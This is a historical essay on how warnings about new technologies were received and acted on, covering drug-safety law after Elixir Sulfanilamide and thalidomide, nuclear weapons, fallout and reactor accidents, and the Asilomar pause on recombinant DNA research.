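Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, with an added section requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. The head of the FDA had pointed out that other drugs were already killing people, including dinitrophenol, which had also caused blindness, but those deaths had not been enough to get the bill passed. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed many people in two months, and their deaths had a single obvious cause.

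Thalidomide had a similar effect in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains that he was concerned with high prices and misleading advertising. His bill was losing momentum when, in July 1962, he alerted the press to birth defects linked to thalidomide abroad. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug because the manufacturer's safety data were inadequate. But Americans now learned that the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who had passed them to about 20,000 patients in a barely regulated trial. The FDA linked the drug to 17 malformed babies born in the United States.

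Both houses of Congress passed Kefauver's revised bill unanimously in October. The FDA had drafted new safety provisions for it, and the price controls in his original version were gone. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer start selling it just because the FDA had not objected within 60 days.

A focusing event gives politicians a reason to act, but they often act on proposals already written for other reasons. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the proof of effectiveness required after the disaster would not have kept it off the market. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that generally favours less regulation, adds that the FDA had already regulated drug safety for more than two decades before the disaster, and that its authors know of no published study showing that drugs have become safer since. That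 criticism is less convincing for the new rules on clinical trials, which addressed the way thousands of Americans had received thalidomide while it was unapproved.

Two laws passed after disasters do not show that disasters usually lead to laws, because people remember the tragedies that led to reform and may forget those that did not. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) lists events that activists have used to argue for new rules, with uneven results. Opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in Europe in the years after mad cow disease spread to humans, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. By contrast, the suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy. AI Impacts says it researched some of its examples less thoroughly than others.

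Slow harms are at a particular disadvantage. No single day of asbestos deaths looked much worse than the day before.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Officials who ignore a warning are not always careless or corrupt. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, which would otherwise happen with probability p. On average the precaution is worth taking only if

p × H > C

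or p > C/H. If the harm would cost 20 times as much as the precaution, a probability above 5% is enough. If it would cost only twice as much, the probability has to be above 50%. A general warning may give officials no way to estimate either p or H.

Agencies also receive many warnings. Suppose an agency gets 100 a year, of which five concern real hazards. Its advisers recognise four of the five but also wrongly endorse one in ten of the other 95, or nine or ten warnings. If the agency acted on every warning its advisers endorsed, about 70% of those warnings would be false alarms. These numbers are invented, but they show that even good advisers will endorse many false alarms when real hazards are rare.

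Acting on a warning can also do serious harm. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade. Critics said the law discouraged research and raised prices. The comparison does not prove that the law caused the whole fall, and some of the missing drugs may have been useless. But if a law delays a good drug, the patients who die waiting for it may never learn that it could have saved them. They are as hard to identify as the victims of a slow poison, and their deaths are unlikely to become a focusing event.

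Thalidomide turned out to have good uses. In 1965 a doctor in Israel tried it as a sedative for patients with a painful complication of leprosy, and researchers came to see that it could treat the complication itself. The FDA allowed its sale in 1998, on condition that doctors and patients registered and that women took regular pregnancy tests. Doctors now also use it to treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. These controls can prevent birth defects, as a permanent worldwide ban would have, while letting other patients benefit from the drug.

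These arguments can justify not banning a product, but they are much weaker reasons not to investigate one. A cheap check can be worth making even when the danger is unlikely. Massengill's chemist could have discovered that his solvent was dangerous by reading existing medical journals or running a few simple animal tests. Not checking also keeps the evidence weak, so officials can keep citing that weakness as a reason to do nothing.

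Waiting for better evidence can also be expensive, because lock-in may raise the cost of the same precaution every year. An official who considers only today's costs and evidence will overlook this increase.

Kelsey's decision on thalidomide shows that officials can respond to a weak warning without treating it as proven. She had seen German reports of nerve damage and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, although the Cato Institute's article says the data then available gave the FDA no reason to suspect birth defects. The 1938 Act required the manufacturer to show its drug was safe, so she did not have to prove it was harmful. A delay also did patients little harm, because other sedatives were available. Lenz and McBride reported their findings while the manufacturer was still trying to satisfy her.

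## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Physicists described the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. The history of nuclear reactors is more mixed. In 1957, the year the first large American nuclear power station started up, the US government published an estimate of how many people a serious accident might kill. But engineers often learned from reactors already in use how a reactor could fail, and more than once a company already had the relevant warning on file when an accident happened.

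### The idea of the bomb

In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined a war in the 1950s in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. No known process could release so much energy on demand, so he invented an element that kept exploding for weeks. His warning was general because nobody in 1914 could check whether such a weapon was possible.

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had read the novel, thought of a possible mechanism in 1933, after he had fled Germany for London. If a neutron could make an atom release energy and two more neutrons, and each of those set off another atom, the number of reactions would double at every step. After n steps it would be 2^n. After 80 steps it would be

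2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, 80 steps take roughly a millionth of a second. But if each reaction leads on average to fewer than one more, the process dies out.

In 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bombs, Szilárd applied for a patent on the chain reaction. He asked for it to be kept secret under a British law that let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown. He did not know of any atom that could sustain such a reaction, so the patent was a less specific warning than it may seem. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Katja Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, why other physicists had paid the idea so little attention. He replied that they did not lack imagination, because the patent depended on a phenomenon nobody had observed. Szilárd planned to bombard many elements with neutrons, starting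 with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks people see the patent as prophetic only because they leave out its mistakes.

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Specific warnings about a uranium bomb therefore date from 1939, six years before the first explosion. Even then, Fermi and other leading physicists thought the danger was too speculative to worry about much.

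### The secrecy campaign

In early 1939 Szilárd asked physicists not to publish on chain reactions because he wanted to keep the discovery from Germany. He persuaded colleagues in the United States, Britain and Denmark, but Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. The group published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April, when it reported that each fission released 3.5 neutrons on average. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project soon followed.

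*New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Grace's 2015 study of Szilárd, states that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. But withholding it would probably have delayed them by months at most, because so many people had the same idea in early 1939.

Szilárd's campaign for secrecy had more effect after it had apparently failed. In 1940 American journals began to hold back sensitive papers, recording the date of each discovery so that its author would still get the credit. Szilárd also persuaded Fermi to withhold results, including one showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet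 physicists noticed that the main American journal was publishing fewer papers on fission, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilárd also wanted the American government to start work before Germany did. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In the usual account, given in Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb.

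The Einstein–Szilárd letter immediately led to a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. Zachary Lerangis recounts in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) that the committee authorised $6,000 for research and took months to pay it. The committee's army member told Szilárd that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that troop morale won wars anyway.

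In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their report to Washington. Briggs filed it without showing it to his colleagues. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied and made the case in person. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took control of the work from the committee. By the end of 1942 the army was building factories. Wellerstein doubts that the timetable would have changed much if Szilárd and Einstein had never written. Other parts of the government were already looking into fission, and the British report would have arrived anyway.

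In her study, Grace reaches a similar conclusion about the letter. She credits Szilárd with several important predictions and finds that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. This may have made little difference, because the German programme fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI notes that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

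In 1939, Szilárd warned the US government that Germany might build an atomic bomb and proposed that the United States protect itself by building one too. He found it much harder to persuade the government when he later asked it to hold back.

### The scientists of 1945

By 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and some of the scientists had begun to worry about what their own governments would do. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project to avoid a postwar arms race. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but the following month the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched.

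At the University of Chicago, younger scientists held seminars on the bomb's consequences although, according to CERN Courier, the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck sent the government the Franck Report, which warned that other countries would catch up within a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to agree on international control. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb somewhere uninhabited. A scientific panel that included Oppenheimer saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

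Szilárd tried several ways to reach the president. In April he had just won his superior's approval to send Roosevelt a memorandum when he heard that Roosevelt had died. In July he organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan. Dozens of project scientists signed it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard*, but Truman probably never saw the petition. The historian Barton Bernstein wrote in Physics Today in 1987 that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had once wanted to imprison Szilárd as a security risk, but that the Secretary of War stopped him.

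International control did become official policy. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, much sooner than Groves had expected.

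Samo Burja and Lerangis studied these efforts and conclude that the scientists failed because they were not the decision-makers. In their view, expertise, prestige, good arguments and even meetings with presidents were not enough, and only a decision-maker can reliably affect a decision.

The contrast between Szilárd and Bush partly supports this. Szilárd had the idea first, but Bush had the authority to turn a small research effort into an industry. Bush also lobbied hard for international control during the war, and in September 1945 he warned Truman in writing against "a secret arms race on atomic energy". He did not get the agreement he wanted, although he had got the bomb he asked for. Oliphant had no official position in the United States, yet he helped to redirect American policy within a few months. What a warning asks for seems to matter at least as much as who gives it. Governments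 at war were much more receptive to scientists who offered them a weapon than to scientists who wanted them to share it with a rival. However, one episode cannot show that advisers always fail, and scientists did have some influence on later arms control.

### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists also considered a much worse accident. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

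People often tell this story as an example of checking too late. CSET has published a version by Jason Matheny, then director of a Georgetown University research centre. He said that Fermi, by one account, had put the probability as high as 10%, and that nobody did the calculations showing it was impossible until after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. He concluded that people should assess technologies beforehand, including AI for missile warning.

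Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a technical report at the Los Alamos laboratory dated 14 August 1946, after the test, but there were earlier calculations. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had worked on the problem as soon as Teller raised it and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski, who studied it in more detail. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, also places Konopinski's result before Trinity and describes Fermi's bets on the end of the world as a joke.

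Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later, so his memory alone is not conclusive. Wellerstein found better evidence, which he discusses on his blog, Restricted Data. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller and his colleagues had therefore reached conclusions before the test. Wellerstein has also seen a reference to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, though not the report itself.

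The 1946 report compares two rates. Fusion adds energy to hot air, and the air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape. Its authors defined a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

A fusion fire in the air can sustain itself only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" uses assumptions meant to exaggerate the danger. It assumes that every direct hit between nuclei causes fusion and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that seemed possible. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceed gains at every temperature the paper considers.

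The margin shrank as the air got hotter. But a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to the most worrying temperatures, and at that size another process would drain energy from the electrons. The report still ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024) argue in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that without measurements, nobody could call ignition impossible in 1945, however unlikely it looked. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the measurements, which showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. The experimenters were not told why the measurements were wanted. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons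 and seawater with twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

Matheny therefore has the order wrong, although he is right that the strongest evidence came afterwards. The people responsible took the false alarm seriously and checked it before going ahead. Their procedure still had a weakness, because those checking the bomb were also building it, and they worked in secret. Arthur Compton, who had discussed the danger with Oppenheimer in 1942, never saw Bethe's calculations and was still uneasy years later. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist from outside the field, objected before the underwater tests of 1946 that even the best mind could not imagine everything that might happen in "new territory".

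### Fallout

A later calculation at Los Alamos underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb released 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 6. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons broke it up and produced more fuel for fusion.

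Radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands in the Marshalls and on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. The whole crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The test was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and fallout became an international issue almost at once.

The size of the explosion was a surprise, but physicists had warned of fallout five years before the first nuclear test. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote the memorandum that persuaded Britain to take the bomb seriously. They warned that wind would carry radioactive material from a bomb and might kill people several miles away. They thought this might make the weapon unsuitable for Britain to use, because it would kill so many civilians.

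At Los Alamos, the physicist Frederick Reines also estimated how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air, in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947). His *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* reviewed the evidence on fallout to help decide whether tests were feasible, given their possible effect on "American lives, well-being, and property". The public saw little of this work, and tests in Nevada began in 1951.

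After 1954 independent scientists could study fallout because it had spread around the world. They were especially concerned about strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium. Grass takes it up, cows pass it into milk, and growing children store it in their bones. In 1958 a group in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition to end nuclear testing. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, replied that the dose to any one person was very small compared with natural radiation. That was usually true, but a small risk to billions of people could still mean many deaths.

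The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union and the United States started again in 1961, and Britain followed in 1962. In 1963 all three signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bomb tests had roughly doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s, and Wiescher and Langanke describe how quickly it fell after the treaty as plants absorbed it. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere after 1963, China until 1980.

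The response took nine years, which is fast compared with lead or asbestos. Visible victims helped, as did instruments that could detect tiny amounts of radioactivity anywhere in the world. The treaty also required fairly little of the governments that signed it. It solved much of the fallout problem but did not address the arms race, since governments could keep developing weapons by testing underground, which the United States and the Soviet Union did until the early 1990s.

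### Estimating reactor accidents

The main danger of a nuclear reactor is that its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape, although the reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. American officials understood this danger in the 1940s and at first kept large reactors away from towns.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory of a hypothetical accident at a reactor about 30 miles from a large city. It estimated that the worst case would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The researchers had no method for calculating how likely this was, so they asked experts. Some declined to give a number, and the others' estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per year for each reactor, which is too wide a range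 for an average to be very informative.

WASH-740 was a specific, official warning, and it led to action, though mainly on who would pay. Insurers would not cover a loss of that size, and companies would not build reactors without insurance. Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and promised government money above what private insurers would provide.

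The next major study, WASH-1400, came out in 1975 under the direction of Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then dozens of American reactors were running. His team did not ask for an overall guess. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and worked out which safety systems would then have to fail. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding up the paths gave a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that the core would melt. For 100 reactors, that means

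100 × 1/20,000 = 0.005 per year

or one melted core every 200 years on average. Most of these accidents would kill few people or none. The summary compared the risk of a reactor accident killing large numbers of people with the risk from meteorites.

The method depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two backup generators in its basement, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the combined risk is about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who leaves out the flood underestimates the risk by a factor of about 11. Adding a third generator in the basement would not help much, because the flood would disable it too.

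In 1978, reviewers for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because shared causes of failure were hard to quantify. They could not say whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary.

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years. At Rasmussen's estimated rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, about 0.7 cores should have melted. At least five had, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, because he had studied only two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. The three Fukushima meltdowns were also not independent, since one tsunami caused them all.

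### Three Mile Island

WASH-1400 was more useful as a guide to what could go wrong. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk, and a combination of the two caused the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Something very similar had already happened on 24 September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Boiling inside the system raised the reading on the water-level gauge, so the operators thought there was too much water and turned down the emergency supply. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes and closed another valve to stop the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and no serious damage followed.

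In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both plants, warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core and damage the fuel. He proposed new instructions for operators. A colleague in another department worried that the instructions might cause a different problem, and that concern went unanswered for months. The company had not sent the instructions to its customers by 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island with the reactor at almost full power. The operators saw a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling. It took them more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

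The containment building held. The presidential commission that investigated the accident expected few or no extra cancers, and blamed attitudes and organisation more than equipment. The NRC ordered changes to training, instruments and emergency procedures, and the industry set up an institute to help plants learn from each other's incidents. Preventing this accident had required only a way to get Dunn's memo to the operators, not a better theory of reactor accidents.

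The Soviet Union had a similar failure before the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. In 1983 engineers starting up a reactor of the same type in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers told other plants about this but did not correct the flaw in time.

### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on Japan's Pacific coast, with its main buildings about 10 metres above sea level. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, using a method civil engineers had published in 2002. That year, a government earthquake panel concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off that coast, including stretches with no record of one.

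In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied the panel's assumption to Fukushima and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The company's managers doubted the assumption and asked the civil engineers' society to study it, but did not build a higher wall or protect the generators in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later an earthquake sent a tsunami of about 15 metres into the plant. The water left only one of the site's emergency generators working, and three reactor cores melted.

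Japanese courts have disagreed about how far this estimate obliged TEPCO to act. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. In 2025 a higher court reversed the decision, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the danger clearly enough, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges. The panel's forecast was uncertain, and closing the plant for years because of it would have been expensive.

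But cheaper precautions were available. Further south, the owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant had begun raising the wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The 2011 wave reached 5.4 metres there, and the new wall was 6.1 metres high. Water came through a section that workers had not finished sealing and knocked out one of three generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. At Fukushima, watertight doors or a generator on higher ground might have prevented much of the damage, even if the managers were right to think the 15.7-metre estimate unlikely.

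### The dates compared

For weapons, "wide use" here means large stockpiles, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The date of effective action is debatable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited the number of countries with the bomb, but the world's stockpile kept growing, to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. It fell only after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cuts, starting in 1987, and thousands of warheads remain.

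The 1957 warning about reactors covered only the general course of a severe accident. Warnings that could have prevented particular accidents came in 1978 for Three Mile Island, 1983 for Chernobyl and 2008 for Fukushima. By then, the Three Mile Island and Fukushima plants were already running, and Chernobyl's fourth reactor was about to start.

| | Nuclear weapons | Fallout from tests | Nuclear reactors |
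|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1945 | 1945 | 1950s |
| Wide use | 1950s | 1950s | 1970s |
| First specific warning | 1939 | 1940 | by 1957 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | 1945 | 1954 near tests, late 1950s worldwide | 1979 for a melted core, 1986 for mass exposure |
| Effective action | from 1987, partial | 1963 | after 1979, 1986 and 2011, for different faults |

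## Genetic engineering

Genetic engineering looks like the clearest exception to the pattern of late warnings and late action. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with a new technique, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The US government issued safety rules in 1976 and had relaxed most of them by late 1982, when the first product, human insulin made by bacteria, went on sale. The epidemic that some biologists had feared has not occurred.

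### The first objection

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. A bacterium that receives it may copy it each time it divides, and may also make the protein that a new gene codes for.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from the virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might settle in people's intestines and spread a cancer-causing gene. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

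His warning was specific, but nobody could say how likely the harm was. Some early polio vaccines had accidentally contained SV40, and by 1973 researchers had seen no change in cancer rates among the millions of people who received them. But Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that when Berg had his own laboratory staff tested, none had fallen ill, but all of them had antibodies to the virus, which showed they had been exposed to what they were handling.

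Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg decided not to put the hybrid DNA into any living cell. But in 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used a simple method that Mertz had helped discover to join pieces of bacterial DNA, and got *E. coli* to copy them. Boyer described the result at a conference that June. Two young researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them.

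### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six other scientists for a day in April 1974. In July he and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

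Some scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed the pause. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels, from minimal to high risk. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. The highest required airlocks, filtered air and a shower on the way out. The participants thought a few experiments, including those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes,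 were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. They expected their first estimates of risk to be largely intuitive, so they proposed starting with strict precautions and revising them as evidence came in.

They also proposed using bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. When the NIH published its guidelines in June 1976, it combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of this biological kind. At the middle biological level, about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive in the outside world. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so if someone spilled 10 millilitres, the expected number of survivors would be

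10 × 10^9 × 10^-8 = 100

For 10 litres the average would be 100,000, which helps explain why the scientists were warier of large volumes. If physical barriers also stopped 999 spills in 1,000 from leaving the building, the average for the small spill would fall from 100 to 0.1. As with the backup generators in a nuclear plant, this assumes the two safeguards fail independently, but a careless researcher might both use the wrong strain and leave the door open.

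### Relaxing the rules

At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, Johnson (1982) explains that other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills between 1976 and 1979, some of which would have required licences or imposed a complete moratorium, but none became law.

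By 1978 the NIH considered its own rules on recombinant DNA unnecessarily strict. Revising them took so long that when officials finished that December, someone sent the responsible cabinet secretary a telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, announcing "Habemus regimen recombinatum". Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH at the time, tells the story in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

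In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted work with that strain from the guidelines. Earlier that year David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, had proposed making the rules voluntary. The advisory committee refused, and the simplified version of April 1982 remained mandatory for institutions that took NIH money.

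### Why the restraint worked

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and their leaders knew each other. Berg could invite most of the important people to one meeting, and anyone who ignored the pause would have had to publish the results where the colleagues who had asked for it would see them. The NIH also paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding. The scientists gave up little, since the pause was short and covered only certain experiments. Nobody yet sold a product that depended on the technique, so there was no lock-in.

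The rules applied to things that people could inspect, such as airlocks and approved strains of bacteria, which are easier to check than what a scientist knows. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) argues that effective controls on technology tend to focus on physical assets.

Scientists could also test for the feared harm. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into weakened bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus. Critics objected that one virus and one kind of bacterium could not represent all the others. But the discovery that animal genes contain interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove, gave scientists another reason to think most natural animal genes would not work properly in bacteria.

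Commercial interest began earlier than is usually said. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. Cohen defended the patent partly by arguing that Stanford could require companies to follow the safety rules as a condition of their licences.

In early 1977, a UCSF researcher racing to clone the insulin gene broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the altered bacteria for a time before destroying them. Someone who studied Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". If Berg had asked for a pause in 1977 instead of 1974, researchers might well have been less willing to agree.

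The guidelines still influenced what companies did. Copying the natural human insulin gene would have required a laboratory of the highest containment level. Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial gene. This avoided the main danger the rules addressed, that natural animal DNA might carry an unknown virus.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* argues that admirers of Asilomar give scientists too much credit. On the evening the NIH guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do the research there at all. A citizens' board met twice a week that autumn, and in February 1977 the city passed its own law, which added inspections and a local biohazards committee to the federal requirements. Several other cities held similar debates. Cambridge later became a centre of the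 biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently did not drive the industry away. Aidinoff and Kaiser are probably right that scientists could not have won public trust on their own. But the scientists had paused their work two years before the Cambridge hearing, and without that pause much riskier work could have begun before then.

### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique for weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but decided against it. They also did not discuss who would profit, although Berg knew about Stanford's patent application and worried that publicity would distract people from safety.

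The narrow agenda at Asilomar made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it also meant that the most famous debate about the dangers of genetic engineering was almost entirely about accidents. In June 1982 the NIH committee voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because an international convention of 1972 already prohibited such weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the convention, but defectors later revealed that it was secretly using genetic engineering in a very large weapons programme. An American funding rule would not have stopped that programme. Scientists who wanted to prevent the worst uses would have needed a way to verify compliance with the convention, and the Asilomar meeting was not going to produce one.

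The biochemist Erwin Chargaff also objected to the NIH's role, arguing that an agency could not properly regulate research it paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In December 1978 the government added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not understand the science, but he came to think that they calmed the dispute.

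### Was the danger real?

By 1982 many scientists believed they had exaggerated the risk. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, became one of the most outspoken critics of the regulations that followed. Others thought the precautions had been sensible, given what people knew at the time.

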